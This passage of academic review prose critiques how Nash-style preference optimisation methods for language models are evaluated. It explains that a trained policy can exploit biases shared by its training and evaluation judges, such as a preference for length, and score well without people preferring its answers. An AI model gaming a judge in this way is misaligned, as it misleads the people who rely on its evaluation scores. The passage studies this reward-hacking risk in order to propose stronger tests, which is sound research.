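Most of these experiments use one model to supply preferences during training and another to compare the trained policies. If both models share a bias, such as one towards long answers, a policy that exploits it will score well in training and evaluation. The method that optimises most strongly for the training model's preferences then looks best, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

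The papers differ in how much the judges used for training and evaluation overlap. Zhang and Ranganath use the same judge for both, which is the right way to measure optimisation but cannot reveal that a policy has exploited the judge. Tiapkin and colleagues use two judges from the same model family, and Nash Prox's lead over online DPO is small enough that a shared bias could account for it. Calandriello and colleagues trained their preference model on human comparisons and used PaLM 2 for evaluation. However, they also used this evaluation process to choose which version of each model to keep, so their results may partly reflect PaLM 2's preferences, even though the final test used different prompts. Horwitz and colleagues also tested their policies with preference models that were not used in training, but those models had learned from the same dataset and could still share its biases.

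A further difficulty for Nash methods is that a model judge can have cyclic preferences on individual prompts, as the AlpacaEval experiments showed. A policy trained to equilibrium against such a judge may mix several responses only because the judge is inconsistent. No single response would then beat the mixture under a similar judge, even if people clearly preferred one of the responses.

A stronger test would be to train a new rival specifically to beat the finished policy, under the same KL limit, and ask people to compare the two. The Nash target is supposed to limit the win rate of the best such rival. Win rates against models trained for other purposes can only show that the policy beats those particular models.
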